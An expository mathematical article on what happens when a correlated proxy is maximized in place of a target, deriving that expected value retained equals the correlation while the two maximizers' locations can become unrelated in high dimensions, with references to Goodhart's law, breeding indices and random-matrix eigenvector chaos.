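# Value retained and location shared when a correlated proxy is maximized

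## What are the two questions, and in what setting can they be answered?

A proxy is a quantity that someone maximizes because the quantity they care about, the target, is too costly or too slow to measure. Test scores, for example, are a proxy for learning. A proxy rarely agrees perfectly with its target, so the option that scores highest on the proxy is usually not the best option by the target. The two questions are how good that option is by the target and how much it resembles the best option.

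The two questions can have completely different answers. Suppose a buyer must pick one design from a catalogue that contains every possible combination of 1,000 yes-or-no choices. It has 2^1000 designs, roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros. The choices interact so much that changing any one of them produces a design of unrelated quality. In effect, each design's quality is an independent draw from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. The buyer can't see quality, only a score on the same scale whose correlation with quality is 0.95, and picks the design with the highest score.

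The highest of that many independent draws lies about 37.1 standard deviations above the average, and this is both the quality of the best design and the score of the chosen one. A design with score s has an expected quality of 0.95s, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.31, so the buyer gets a quality of about 35.3, give or take 0.3. That is 95% of the highest quality in the catalogue. But the chance that the chosen design is also the best one is far below one in a million, and if they differ, the chosen one is equally likely to be any of the other entries. It agrees with the best design on about 500 of the 1,000 choices, the same number expected from coin flips.

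Real catalogues have more structure than this, but total disorder is not required. Chatterjee (2008), in *Chaos, concentration, and multiple valleys*, analysed the NK model from evolutionary biology. In this model, a genome has N genes, each in one of two versions, and each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own version and those of K neighbours. The catalogue is the case K = N − 1, apart from a change of scale. Chatterjee proved that when N and K are both large, many genomes come close to the maximum fitness while being very different from one another. He conceded that his bounds are too weak to be relevant at realistic values of N and K.

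### Value retained and location shared

The target, H, is the function whose value matters. The proxy, P, is the function that someone maximizes in its place. The maximizer of a function is the option at which it takes its highest value; write x_H for the target's maximizer and x_P for the proxy's. Value retained is then

(H(x_P) − m) / (H(x_H) − m),

where m is the target's average, the value to expect from an option picked blindly. A blind pick scores 0 on this measure and the best option scores 1. Negative values are possible, and they mean that maximizing the proxy did worse than not looking at all.

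Without subtracting the average, the ratio of the two qualities would depend on an arbitrary constant. Adding 1,000 to the quality of every design in the catalogue changes no decision, but it raises the raw ratio from 0.95 to 1,035.3/1,037.1, or 0.998. It would raise the ratio for a useless score too. Value retained is measured from the average, so it stays at 0.95 when any constant is added to every quality, or when every quality is multiplied by any positive factor.

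Location shared is how close x_P is to x_H, so it depends on how closeness is measured. The usual measure is the overlap, which is the cosine of the angle between two points on a sphere. It is 1 if the points are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. On a sphere of radius 1, two points with overlap u are a straight-line distance of √(2(1 − u)) apart. For designs made of yes-or-no choices, with yes coded as +1 and no as −1, the overlap is the fraction of choices on which two designs agree minus the fraction on which they disagree, so it is 0 when they agree on half.

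Choosing a different distance can reverse the conclusion. Chatterjee measures the closeness of two genomes by how strongly their fitnesses covary, which in the NK model means counting the stretches of K + 1 neighbouring genes on which they match exactly. For example, if N = 1,000, K = 99 and two genomes differ at every hundredth gene, they agree on 990 genes, for an overlap of 0.98. But every stretch of 100 neighbouring genes contains one of the differences, so Chatterjee's measure of their closeness is zero. Both measures are valid, and the appropriate one depends on why resemblance matters.

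Researchers in different fields have tended to ask different questions about the same function. Montanari (2026) follows one random function through several fields in *Spin Glass Concepts in Computer Science, Statistics, and Learning*. Computer scientists want an algorithm that finds any option reaching a stated fraction of the maximum. A statistician may be maximizing the function to recover something hidden, such as which of two communities each member of a network belongs to. The statistician then judges the result by its overlap with the true division, so a wrong division is a failure even if its value is high.

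### Gaussian random functions and the standard pair

Almost nothing holds for every target and every proxy, because a proxy can be designed to match the target nearly everywhere and still peak where the target is low. One alternative is to draw the functions at random and ask what typically happens. Benning (2025), in *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization*, argues for this approach in optimization generally, because the worst-case functions that defeat every search method are built to return zero wherever the searcher looks, and a function picked at random is unlikely to do that. Geostatistics, machine learning and the physics of disordered materials arrived at random functions independently, and each has its own vocabulary for them.

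A random function assigns a random variable to every option. It is Gaussian if its values at any finite set of options are jointly normal. Its distribution then depends only on its mean at each option, which is zero here, and the covariance R(x, y) between its values at options x and y. If the covariance stays high between neighbouring options, the function has broad, smooth hills. If the covariance is zero between any two distinct options, their values are independent, as in the catalogue above.

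To get a proxy with a chosen correlation, draw the target H, draw an independent copy H′ with the same distribution, and mix them:

P = ρH + √(1 − ρ²) H′.

The squares of the weights add up to 1, so P has the same covariance as H and, taken alone, is exactly the same kind of function. The covariance between H(x) and P(y) is ρR(x, y), so at any fixed option the target and proxy have correlation ρ over the random draw. H can also be written in terms of P as H = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) H″, where H″ = √(1 − ρ²) H − ρH′ is independent of P. The buyer's expected quality of 0.95s came from this relation.

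The mathematical literature studies the same pair of functions in other notation, so its theorems about how a maximizer responds to disturbance also apply to proxies. Chatterjee writes ρ as e^(−t) and treats t as the size of a disturbance, so a correlation of 0.95 is a disturbance of about 0.05. Chen and Sen (2015), in *Parisi formula, disorder chaos and fluctuation for the ground state energy*, give both functions a common random part with weight √t and each function its own random part with weight √(1 − t). Multiplying out the covariances gives the standard pair with ρ = t, provided that the functions have no fixed component in common.

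The pair models a proxy under favorable assumptions. The proxy's errors are as smooth across options as the target, have normal tails, and are equally large on average at every option, so the proxy isn't systematically unreliable in any region.

### Goodhart's law and the alignment question

Dividing P by ρ doesn't move its maximizer, and it turns the proxy into the target plus independent noise. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, list a proxy of this form, goal plus normal noise, as the simplest of four ways in which Goodhart's law can operate. The law, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure, began as a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, and Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern later gave it its familiar form. Recent formal work, such as *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), is mostly about what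 happens to the correlation under optimization pressure. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, also consider the expected value of the goal, and they find that for normal variables the two behave differently. If we apply their formulas to the catalogue and keep only the designs that score above 30, the correlation between score and quality falls from 0.95 to about 0.1, but average quality is still about 0.95 times the average score. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign". They define all their outcomes by correlation and expected value, so their definitions don't take into account where the selected options lie.

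Scott Garrabrant proposed studying random targets and proxies in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. He suggested generating a random target and an imperfect proxy for it, optimizing the proxy, and seeing what happens to the target. His concern was human approval. A system that designs rockets might search for designs that a human would approve of, according to an accurate model of that human, and with enough search the approval could stop reflecting the rocket's merits. Some of those who answered him doubted that random functions were a good place to start. They argued that people pick metrics through mistaken causal reasoning rather than at random, as in the old story of the Soviet factories that were judged on the number of nails they made and so produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The objection is fair because the model uses independent noise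 to isolate what selection alone does to an imperfect proxy, and so leaves out mistakes about causes.

### High dimension and the quadratic model

The dimension N is the number of coordinates needed to specify an option. The theorems concern the high-dimensional limit, in which N grows without bound while ρ stays fixed. Saying that location shared "falls to zero" means that the overlap is arbitrarily small for large enough N, which does not by itself determine the overlap at N = 20.

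Two points picked at random on a sphere in N dimensions have a typical overlap of 1/√N, which falls from 0.58 in three dimensions to 0.01 in ten thousand. In high dimensions, two unrelated points therefore usually have an overlap near zero, and the sphere has room for an enormous number of mutually unrelated points.

The workhorse example is a random quadratic function on a sphere. Draw a symmetric N × N matrix A with normal entries, independent apart from the symmetry, with variance 1/N off the diagonal and 2/N on it. For every point x on the sphere of radius √N, set

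H(x) = ½ xᵀAx.

Montanari studies this function across different fields, mostly restricting x to strings of +1 and −1. Chen and Sen study it on the sphere.

Its maximizer has a simple description. A symmetric matrix has N perpendicular directions v₁, …, v_N, its eigenvectors, along which it only stretches or flips, by factors λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_N called eigenvalues. Give the eigenvectors length 1 and write x in terms of them:

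H(x) = ½ [λ₁(x·v₁)² + … + λ_N(x·v_N)²].

The squares (x·vᵢ)² add up to N, because x has length √N. So H(x) is N/2 times a weighted average of the eigenvalues, and it is largest when all the weight is on λ₁. The maximum is Nλ₁/2, and the two maximizers are the top eigenvector scaled to length √N and its negative. Since x and −x have the same value, overlap in this model means absolute overlap.

Chen and Sen's formula for the limiting maximum gives 1 per coordinate here, so the peak is about N high. The standard deviation at a single fixed option is √(N/2). With N = 10,000, the peak is therefore about 141 standard deviations above the average, and no sample of practical size would come near it. The target values of two options with overlap u have correlation u², so at an overlap of 0.1 the correlation is 0.01 and the values are almost independent.

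In the standard pair, the proxy is also quadratic, with matrix B = ρA + √(1 − ρ²) A′, where A′ is an independent copy of A. Both questions then concern the correlated matrices A and B. Value retained compares xᵀAx at the top eigenvector of B with the maximum of xᵀAx. Location shared is the overlap between the top eigenvectors of A and B.

### The linear case, where the two answers coincide

Linear functions are simpler still. Let H(x) = a·x and P(x) = b·x on the unit sphere, where a and b are vectors of length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is ρ. Other lengths would rescale the functions without moving their maximizers. Both functions average zero over the sphere because the value at −x cancels the value at x.

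The value a·x is the cosine of the angle between a and x. It cannot exceed 1, and it equals 1 only at x = a. So the target's maximizer is a, the proxy's maximizer is b, and the rest is substitution:

value retained = H(b)/H(a) = (a·b)/(a·a) = ρ,

overlap = a·b = ρ.

With ρ = 0.95, the two maximizers are 18 degrees apart and the proxy's maximizer retains 95% of the value. With ρ = 0.5, they are 60 degrees apart and it retains half. These figures don't depend on the dimension, and random coefficients change them little. If the entries of a are independent normal draws and b comes from the standard recipe, the cosine between a and b typically differs from ρ by only about 0.001 when ρ = 0.95 and N = 10,000.

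The two answers agree here because an option's target value, as a fraction of the maximum, equals its overlap with the best option. A smooth hill with a single summit, which is what most people picture when they imagine maximizing something over one or two variables, behaves similarly. A climber who knows how far below the summit they are also knows roughly how far away it is. This equality doesn't hold in the quadratic model, where an option can have no overlap with the top eigenvector and still have value from the other N − 1. That makes disorder chaos possible, where a small random change to a function moves its maximizer to an almost unrelated place.

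## How much of the target's value does the proxy's maximizer keep?

In the standard pair, the proxy's maximizer keeps a fraction ρ of the target's maximum value, so a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 leads to an option worth about 90% as much as the best one. The same fraction appeared in the catalogue, where the designs are unrelated, and in the linear case, where there is a single smooth hill. One short calculation covers both cases and every Gaussian random function between them.

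### The derivation

Take the relation behind the buyer's expected quality, and write W for the part of the target that is independent of the proxy (H″ in the earlier notation):

H = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) W.

Since W = √(1 − ρ²) H − ρH′, the covariance between P(x) and W(y) is

ρ√(1 − ρ²) R(x, y) − ρ√(1 − ρ²) R(x, y) = 0

for every pair of options x and y. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so someone who knew the proxy's score at every option would still know nothing about W.

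At the proxy's maximizer, the relation becomes

H(x_P) = ρP(x_P) + √(1 − ρ²) W(x_P).

Here P(x_P) is simply the proxy's maximum. The location x_P depends on P alone, so W(x_P) is the value of W at an option that someone picked without looking at W, and it averages zero over the random draw. That leaves

E[H(x_P)] = ρ E[max P] = ρ E[max H],

where E stands for the average over random draws. The last step holds because P, taken alone, is the same kind of random function as H and therefore has the same expected maximum. Dividing by E[max H] gives ρ.

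The dimension N does not appear in this calculation. The function's shape, which R describes, affects the height of the maximum, but that height multiplies both sides and cancels, so the result is the same whether the function has one hill or 2^1000 unrelated peaks. The distance between the two maximizers doesn't matter either, because the calculation never uses the location of x_H.

This result relies on all the assumptions of the standard pair: joint normality, the same correlation at every option, the same covariance for target and proxy, and a mean of zero everywhere. The search must also find the true maximizer of P, and the choice must depend on P alone. A buyer who checked the actual quality of the ten highest-scoring designs would violate this last condition and retain a fraction slightly above ρ. Violating the other conditions can raise or lower the fraction.

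Animal breeders and personnel psychologists were using the same fraction in the 1940s for livestock and job applicants. Hazel (1943) considered breeders who can't observe an animal's genetic merit, so they select on an index of its visible traits. He gave the genetic gain as the product of the selected animals' average lead on the index, in standard deviations, the correlation between index and merit, and the standard deviation of merit. A perfect index would have a correlation of 1, so an imperfect one achieves a share of the possible gain equal to its correlation.

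*A new coefficient* (Brogden, 1949) defines this share as "selective efficiency", the gain over random selection from using a predictor, divided by the gain from selecting the same number of people on the criterion itself. This is value retained for a group instead of a single winner. In the paper's worked example, a yes-or-no predictor selects 12 of 51 people. Those 12 average 4.91 on the criterion, compared with 4.00 for all 51 and 6.02 for the best 12, so the efficiency is 0.91/2.02, or 0.45.

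Brogden showed that selective efficiency equals the correlation at every cutoff if the average criterion score rises linearly with the predictor and the two sets of scores have distributions of the same form. Neither condition requires normality. In the derivation above, the corresponding facts about the standard pair are that the target averages ρ times the proxy and that their maxima are equally high on average.

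He also pointed out that the criterion's units must represent equal increments of whatever matters, as must the units in any statement about a percentage of value. Counts of objects produced or errors made satisfy this condition well enough, but he thought it would probably be impossible to decide whether ratings do. If the target is a rating from 1 to 10, and the step from 9 to 10 matters more than the step from 5 to 6, then a proxy that retains 90% of the rating may retain much less of what the rating stands for.

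### From the average to a single draw

A fraction that averages 0.9 could still vary widely between draws. How much it varies depends on how high the maximum is relative to the spread of a single option.

Suppose every option has the same standard deviation σ. Because the choice of x_P ignores W, the leftover W(x_P) has exactly the spread of one option, σ, however many options the search has gone through. The proxy's maximum varies as well, but by a general bound that Chatterjee takes as his starting point, its standard deviation is never more than σ, whatever the correlations among the options. The two are independent, so the variance of H(x_P) is at most

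ρ²σ² + (1 − ρ²)σ² = σ².

The target's value at the option that maximizes the proxy therefore varies no more than its value at an option fixed in advance. If the maximum is many σ high, this variation is a small fraction of the maximum.

Chatterjee proved a version with explicit probabilities as a step towards his theorem on how unstable the maximizer's location is. The chance that H(x_P) differs from ρ E[max H] by x or more is at most 4e^(−x²/4σ²). For x = 6σ, this bound is about 1 in 2,000. The maximum is about 37σ in the catalogue and about √(2N) times σ in the quadratic model. In both cases, a difference of 6σ is a modest share of the maximum, and that share shrinks as N grows.

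In the quadratic model with N = 1,000 and ρ = 0.9, a single option's value has a standard deviation of √500, or 22.4, and the maximum is about 1,000. The leftover contributes a standard deviation of 0.436 × 22.4 ≈ 9.7, which is about 1% of the maximum. The maxima of the target and the proxy each vary by about 6, according to the Tracy–Widom law for the largest eigenvalue of a large random matrix. Including this variation leaves the standard deviation of the retained fraction near 0.01, so nearly every draw gives a fraction between 0.87 and 0.93. With N = 100,000, the standard deviation would be about 0.001.

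The NK model is a good check on the claim that the landscape's shape doesn't matter, because it ranges from a single peak at K = 0, where each gene contributes to fitness separately, to a landscape as disordered as the catalogue at K = N − 1. Chatterjee showed that when fitness is the sum of the genes' contributions, the expected maximum lies between N/√π and N√(2 ln 2) for every K. For N = 1,000, that is between 564 and 1,177, while a single genome's fitness has a standard deviation of about 32. With a proxy of correlation 0.9, the leftover is worth between about 1% and 2.5% of the maximum, so the retained fraction is consistently close to 0.9 across draws for every K.

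With few options, the average result still holds, but single draws are much less reliable. Statisticians call the target value of an option ranked by another variable a concomitant. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) gives David and Galambos's formulas for its mean and variance when the pairs of values are independent draws from a normal distribution. If the buyer has only ten designs and a score with ρ = 0.9, the expected quality is 1.54 for the best design and 1.39, or 90% as much, for the chosen one. But the standard deviation of the chosen design's quality is 0.68. The buyer will often get the best design and occasionally get one that is worse than average.

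### Maxwell's advice and Wentworth's conclusion

John Maxwell reached the same conclusion without the algebra in 2019, when answering Garrabrant's question about random targets and proxies. He wrote that if the proxy is the target plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, "you're still best off maximizing the heck out of that proxy", because the proxy's highest point tends to be where the noise and the target are both high.

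We can use the standard pair to calculate how much of the winning score comes from the target and how much from the noise. At the proxy's maximizer, the target H averages ρ times its expected maximum and, by the same argument, the noise H′, an independent copy of H, averages √(1 − ρ²) times its own. Weighting them as in P = ρH + √(1 − ρ²) H′, the target supplies a share ρ² of the proxy's expected maximum and the noise supplies 1 − ρ². With ρ = 0.9, that is 81% from the target and 19% from the noise. With ρ = 0.5, 75% comes from the noise, but maximizing the proxy can still be well worthwhile because the chosen option has, on average, half of the target's expected maximum.

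In *Constructing Goodhart*, John Wentworth took up Maxwell's answer and looked for a model in which optimizing something close to the real objective gives worse results than not optimizing at all. He found it surprisingly hard to construct one. For a proxy equal to the objective plus random error, he concluded that "absent some much more substantive assumptions, there is no Goodhart effect".

By that measure he is right about the standard pair, where the expected value retained is positive for any positive ρ. Each additional point of proxy score also raises the target by ρ points on average, however high the score already is. A larger search helps too. In a catalogue of 2^100 designs, the best has a quality of about 11.5, and a buyer who picks by a score that has a correlation of 0.9 with quality gets about 10.4. With 2^1000 designs, the same buyer gets about 33.4.

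Wentworth expected random causal networks to behave the same way, at least at first. In his version of the nail factory, the proxy is the number of nails, and the shape of the mould affects both their number and their size. A mould set at random is as likely to be too big as too small, so shrinking it to get more nails is as likely to improve their size as to harm it. This resembles the role of W in the derivation, because the part of the objective that the proxy misses is as likely to go up as down. He expected trouble in real systems because he thought they usually start from points that people have already optimized.

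Majka and El-Mhamdi allowed the proxy's error to depend on the target, assuming that the two are jointly normal and that the target varies more than the error. The target's average value still rises in proportion to the proxy threshold. The constant of proportionality is the covariance between target and proxy divided by the proxy's variance, which is the slope of the ordinary regression line. An error that partly offsets the target makes this slope different from what it would be with independent noise, but the average keeps rising as long as the covariance is positive.

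The shape of the error's distribution matters more. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* supports optimizing as hard as possible when an independent error is light-tailed, as a normally distributed error is, but advises against optimizing too hard when extreme errors are common enough to make it heavy-tailed. Maxwell also warned that his assumption of constant noise can fail. For example, a machine-learning model is likely to make larger errors on inputs unlike its training data, and the highest scores might then come from those inputs.

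### How many options are better?

The option that maximizes the proxy can keep 90% of the target's value without ranking near the top. The independent-options model shows how many better options there can be.

Suppose there are 2^N options whose target values are independent normal draws with standard deviation 1. The chance that any one of them exceeds a large height h is about e^(−h²/2), ignoring a factor in front that changes much more slowly. The maximum is near the height at which we expect only about one option to remain, so

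2^N e^(−h²/2) = 1, which gives h = √(2N ln 2).

The proxy's choice has a target value near ρh. The share of all options above that height is

e^(−ρ²h²/2) = 2^(−ρ²N),

and multiplying by the total number of options gives

number of better options ≈ 2^(N(1 − ρ²)).

For N = 100 and ρ = 0.9, the exponent is 19, so about half a million (2^19) of the 2^100 options beat the proxy's choice. That choice is still in the top 2^(−81) of all options, or roughly the top one in 2.4 trillion trillion.

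The reason is that height grows only with the square root of the exponent. Since 0.9² = 0.81, an option at 90% of the maximum height is what we would expect as the best of a sample of 2^81. Searching the whole collection with a proxy that has a correlation of 0.9 therefore gives about as much target value as using a perfect measure on a random sample of one option in every 2^19, which leaves out 99.9998% of the options.

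These counts hold only to leading exponential order because they ignore prefactors, the slowly changing factors in front of the exponentials. Including the prefactors for N = 100 and ρ = 0.9 lowers the typical number of better options from about 520,000 to about 190,000. This number also varies far more between draws than the retained value does. The leftover W typically shifts the chosen option's target value by about 0.44, or only 4%, but options are so much more numerous at slightly lower values that a shift of this size changes the number of better ones by a factor of roughly 100. Any number from 2,000 to 17 million would be unremarkable.

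The upper limit on the count holds whether or not the options are independent. Chatterjee gets the corresponding bound by adding up each option's chance of being that high, which gives the expected count whatever the correlations among the options. With n options, he finds at most about n^(1 − ρ²) near the height of the proxy's choice, provided the maximum is close to the greatest height that n normal variables can reach on average. If the options are independent, the actual count is close to this limit.

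The gap between value and rank widens as N grows. The retained fraction stays at ρ, while the number of better options rises exponentially for any fixed correlation below 1:

| Correlation and value retained | Better options, N = 100 | Better options, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 2^2 | about 2^20 |
| 0.95 | about 2^10 | about 2^98 |
| 0.9 | about 2^19 | about 2^190 |
| 0.5 | about 2^75 | about 2^750 |

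With a correlation of 0.99, the chosen option is among the best handful when N = 100, but about a million options are better than it when N = 1,000. The buyer in the original catalogue, with a correlation of 0.95, passed over roughly 2^98 better designs.

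## Why can the two maximizers end up unrelated?

The designs in the catalogue have no order, so the 2^98 better ones could be anywhere in it. When similar options have similar values, the better options might all surround the target's maximizer, as they do on a single smooth hill, or they might be scattered over distant peaks. If they are scattered, even a small error in the proxy can leave the two maximizers unrelated. Physicists call this disorder chaos, where "disorder" means the function's random coefficients.

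Chatterjee found a way to detect disorder chaos without looking at locations, using only how much the height of the maximum varies from one random draw of the function to the next. If the height varies unusually little, the location is unstable.

### Chatterjee's identity

Suppose that every option's value has the same variance, σ². The covariance R(x_H, x_P) between the two maximizers' locations equals σ² if they coincide, and it is near zero if the value at one location carries almost no information about the value at the other. Its average over random draws, as a share of σ², is

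C(ρ) = E[R(x_H, x_P)] / σ².

In the linear case C(ρ) is the expected overlap, and in the quadratic model it is the expected squared overlap. The identity is

Var(max H) / σ² = ∫₀¹ C(ρ) dρ.

If we plot C against the proxy's correlation, the area under the curve is the variance of the maximum divided by the variance of a single option. Chatterjee's version uses a disturbance of random size t, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The variance of the maximum equals the expected covariance between the original maximizer and the maximizer after the disturbance. The correlation e^(−t) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so averaging over t gives the same integral.

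Two earlier examples confirm this. In the linear case, let the entries of the target's vector a be independent standard normal draws. The value at a fixed option has variance 1, and the maximum is the length of a, which has variance of about 1/2 in high dimension. The expected overlap C(ρ) is about ρ, so the area under its curve from ρ = 0 to 1 is also about 1/2.

Different designs in the catalogue have zero covariance, so C(ρ) is the chance that the proxy picks the best design. The highest of n independent standard normal draws has a variance of about π²/(12 ln n), or 0.0012 for n = 2^1000. A proxy whose correlation is drawn at random between 0 and 1 therefore picks the best design about 0.12% of the time.

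### Why the identity holds

The proof is based on how the expected product E[max H · max P] changes as ρ rises from 0 to 1. At ρ = 0, H and P are independent and have the same distribution, so the expected product is (E[max H])². At ρ = 1, they are the same function, so it is E[(max H)²]. The total increase is therefore the variance of max H. The remaining step is to show that the expected product grows at the rate E[R(x_H, x_P)].

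When ρ rises slightly, the proxy's maximum changes by as much as the proxy's value changes at x_P. Any shift of the maximizer itself has only a second-order effect. Differentiating P = ρH + √(1 − ρ²) H′ at a fixed option gives

H − ρH′/√(1 − ρ²) = W/√(1 − ρ²),

where W = √(1 − ρ²) H − ρH′ is independent of the proxy, as before. The product therefore grows at the rate

E[max H · W(x_P)] / √(1 − ρ²).

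The next step uses Gaussian integration by parts. For a standard normal variable Z and a smooth function f, E[Z f(Z)] = E[f′(Z)], because the slope of the bell curve at z is −z times its height. For jointly normal variables, the expected product of W(y) and a function of all the W values is a sum over options x. Each term is R(x, y) times the expected rate at which the function increases with W(x).

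Hold P fixed, which also fixes x_P and leaves W unaffected, and let the function be max H. Since H = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) W, raising W(x) raises the target's maximum at the rate √(1 − ρ²) if x is the target's maximizer, and not at all otherwise. Only one term of the sum survives:

E[max H · W(x_P)] = √(1 − ρ²) E[R(x_H, x_P)].

The square roots cancel, leaving the required rate. Chatterjee proved this for finitely many options and extended it to a sphere with finer and finer nets of points.

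### A steady maximum means an unstable location

Chatterjee proved that C(ρ) is never negative and never falls as ρ rises. Without this result, a small area under the curve could still include a tall bump at a moderate correlation, because the identity constrains only the area. C can't be negative because H and P can be generated separately from a third function, each with correlation √ρ to it. Once the third function is fixed, x_H and x_P are independent picks from the same distribution. The average covariance between two such picks is the variance of a weighted average of the function's values, and a variance can't be negative. The proof that C never falls is longer, but it also involves writing the relevant quantity as an average of squares.

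Since the curve never falls, it is at least C(ρ) high everywhere to the right of ρ. A rectangle of height C(ρ) and width 1 − ρ therefore fits under it, so

C(ρ) ≤ (Var(max H) / σ²) / (1 − ρ).

Suppose the variance of the maximum is one ten-thousandth that of a single option. At ρ = 0.99 the bound gives C ≤ 0.01, so an error that reduces the value by about 1% makes the two locations almost unrelated. C stays near zero for most values of ρ and rises to 1 only as ρ approaches 1.

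The area also has an upper limit. It is at most ρC(ρ) to the left of ρ and at most 1 − ρ to the right:

Var(max H) / σ² ≤ ρC(ρ) + (1 − ρ).

If the locations are almost unrelated at some correlation close to 1, both terms are small, and the maximum must be steady.

Chatterjee calls a sequence of functions superconcentrated if the variance of the maximum becomes negligible relative to σ² as the dimension grows. He calls it chaotic if C(ρ) tends to zero for some sequence of correlations that tends to 1. The two inequalities show that each property implies the other.

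Intuitively, if the maximum always stayed in one place, its height would vary about as much as a single option's value. If many unrelated places are nearly as high, another becomes the maximum whenever the value at one is low, so the location changes while the height hardly does. In the NK model, for example, Chatterjee bounded the variance of the maximum fitness by a constant times N/K, while a single genome's fitness has variance N. The ratio falls like 1/K, so the best genome becomes less stable as more genes interact.

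For some functions, the height of the maximum is enough to establish chaos. With n options, the expected maximum m can't exceed σ√(2 ln n), which independent options nearly reach. Chatterjee proved that any sequence of functions that comes close to this limit is chaotic, even if its options are strongly dependent. Suppose m is close to the limit. By the earlier calculations, the proxy's maximizer has a target value near ρm and a noise value H′ near √(1 − ρ²) m. At most about n^(1 − ρ²) options share that target value, and the highest noise value that so many options can be expected to reach is almost exactly √(1 − ρ²) m.

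Some options have values whose correlation with the value at x_H is at least r. Their noise values all include the same part of H′(x_H), which averages zero, and only the remainder varies between them. This lowers the highest noise value they can reach by a factor of √(1 − r²), which is too low for any of them to maximize the proxy, so the proxy's maximizer must lie outside this group.

### How quickly is location lost?

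In the quadratic model, the maximum is Nλ₁/2. For large N, the top eigenvalue λ₁ is about 2 plus N^(−2/3) times a variable that follows the Tracy–Widom law, which has a variance of about 1.61. The variance of the maximum is therefore about 0.40 N^(2/3), and dividing by the single-option variance, N/2, gives 0.80 N^(−1/3). The bound becomes

E[overlap²] ≤ 0.8 N^(−1/3) / (1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.9 and N = 1,000, this is 0.8, which still allows an overlap of about 0.9. With N = 1,000,000 it is 0.08, which limits the typical overlap to 0.28. This bound alone guarantees a typical overlap below 0.1 only above about 500 million dimensions.

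The constant 0.8 comes from a calculation that assumes N is large enough for the Tracy–Widom law to apply. Chatterjee proved the inequality for matrices with complex entries, with an unspecified constant. In *Generalized noise sensitivity of eigenvectors*, Zhu and Kunisky (2026) proved the corresponding limit for real matrices, in which the expected squared overlap tends to zero whenever (1 − ρ)N^(1/3) grows without bound. They also covered the other eigenvectors. Those in the middle of the spectrum lose their location when 1 − ρ is only slightly larger than 1/N, so the maximizer is among the most stable eigenvectors of the matrix.

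The maximizer becomes unstable because the second eigenvector, which is perpendicular to the first, has nearly the same target value. Its value is lower by only about N^(−2/3) of the maximum, which is 1% for N = 1,000 and 0.01% for N = 1,000,000. The noise in the proxy's matrix mixes the two eigenvectors with a typical strength of √((1 − ρ²)/N). This equals the gap between their eigenvalues, also about N^(−2/3), when 1 − ρ² is about N^(−1/3). If 1 − ρ² is much smaller than this, the noise is too weak relative to the gap to move the maximizer far.

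*Noise sensitivity of the top eigenvector of a Wigner matrix* (Bordenave, Lugosi and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) showed that the transition occurs at this scale. When randomly chosen entries of the matrix are replaced with fresh draws, the old and new top eigenvectors are almost parallel if far fewer than N^(5/3) entries are replaced, and almost perpendicular if far more are. Since the matrix has N² entries, the transition comes when the replaced fraction is around N^(−1/3). Replacing a fraction p of the entries leaves a correlation of 1 − p, so in 1,000,000 dimensions the transition is near ρ = 0.99. With a correlation of 0.9999, the proxy's maximizer would still be in nearly the right location in that many dimensions, and would be far from it only in far larger ones.

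Above the transition, the actual overlap is probably much smaller than the bound. Bun, Bouchaud and Potters (2016), in *On the overlaps between eigenvectors of correlated random matrices*, derived the average squared overlap between eigenvectors of two large matrices that share part of their randomness. If we apply their formula to the standard pair and extend it to the edge of the spectrum, where the top eigenvector is, the result is

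E[overlap²] ≈ (1 + ρ) / ((1 − ρ)³ N).

The extension to the edge is an extrapolation, and it makes sense only if 1 − ρ is well above N^(−1/3). With ρ = 0.9 and N = 1,000, it would give an impossible 1.9. In higher dimensions, the estimate soon falls far below the bound:

| Dimension N | Upper bound on squared overlap, ρ = 0.9 | Estimate, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 0.002 |
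| 1,000,000,000 | 0.008 | 0.000002 |

The bound is loose because it allows the area under the curve to be spread evenly between ρ and 1, when nearly all of it lies within a few multiples of N^(−1/3) of ρ = 1. This is even clearer for the catalogue, where the bound allows a 2.4% chance of picking the best design at ρ = 0.95. Chatterjee also has a sharper inequality, based on how quickly noise breaks up rare events, which limits the chance to n^(−(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)) for n independent options. For the catalogue, that is about 1 in 50 million.

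For other functions, the proven rates are much weaker. Chatterjee's opening example is the directed polymer, a path that moves up or to the right at each step through a grid of independent normal numbers. A path's value is the sum of the numbers along it, and the covariance between two paths' values is the number of points they share. The variance of the best sum therefore equals the expected number of points that the best paths share before and after a disturbance of random size. For paths of length n, he proved that once t reaches 1/√(ln n), the two best paths share on average at most a constant times n/√(ln n) points. He cautioned that this shows chaos only in principle, since √(ln n) grows too slowly to matter in practice even when n is around Avogadro's number (√(ln n) is then about 7.4).

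### Zero overlap at every correlation below 1

A small C(ρ) doesn't always mean a small overlap. If the target is a random polynomial on the sphere in which every term multiplies four coordinates, the values at two options with overlap u have a correlation of u⁴. C can then be as low as 0.06 while the overlap is still 0.5. Chen and Sen avoided this problem by controlling the overlap directly. Their functions are sums of random polynomials of degree two, four, six and so on, in any proportions. Provided that the target and proxy have no shared component, they proved that for every ρ strictly between 0 and 1 the overlap between the maximizers tends to zero as N grows. (With a shared component, it tends to a positive constant instead.)

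The limiting overlap is zero at ρ = 0.999 and jumps to 1 at ρ = 1, while the fraction of the value retained approaches 1 smoothly. The theorem gives no rate, so it doesn't show how many dimensions are needed for the overlap to be near zero at ρ = 0.999. In the quadratic case, the N^(−1/3) scale implies that N would have to be well above a billion. Chen and Sen restricted the polynomials to even degrees for technical reasons and hoped the results would be extended.

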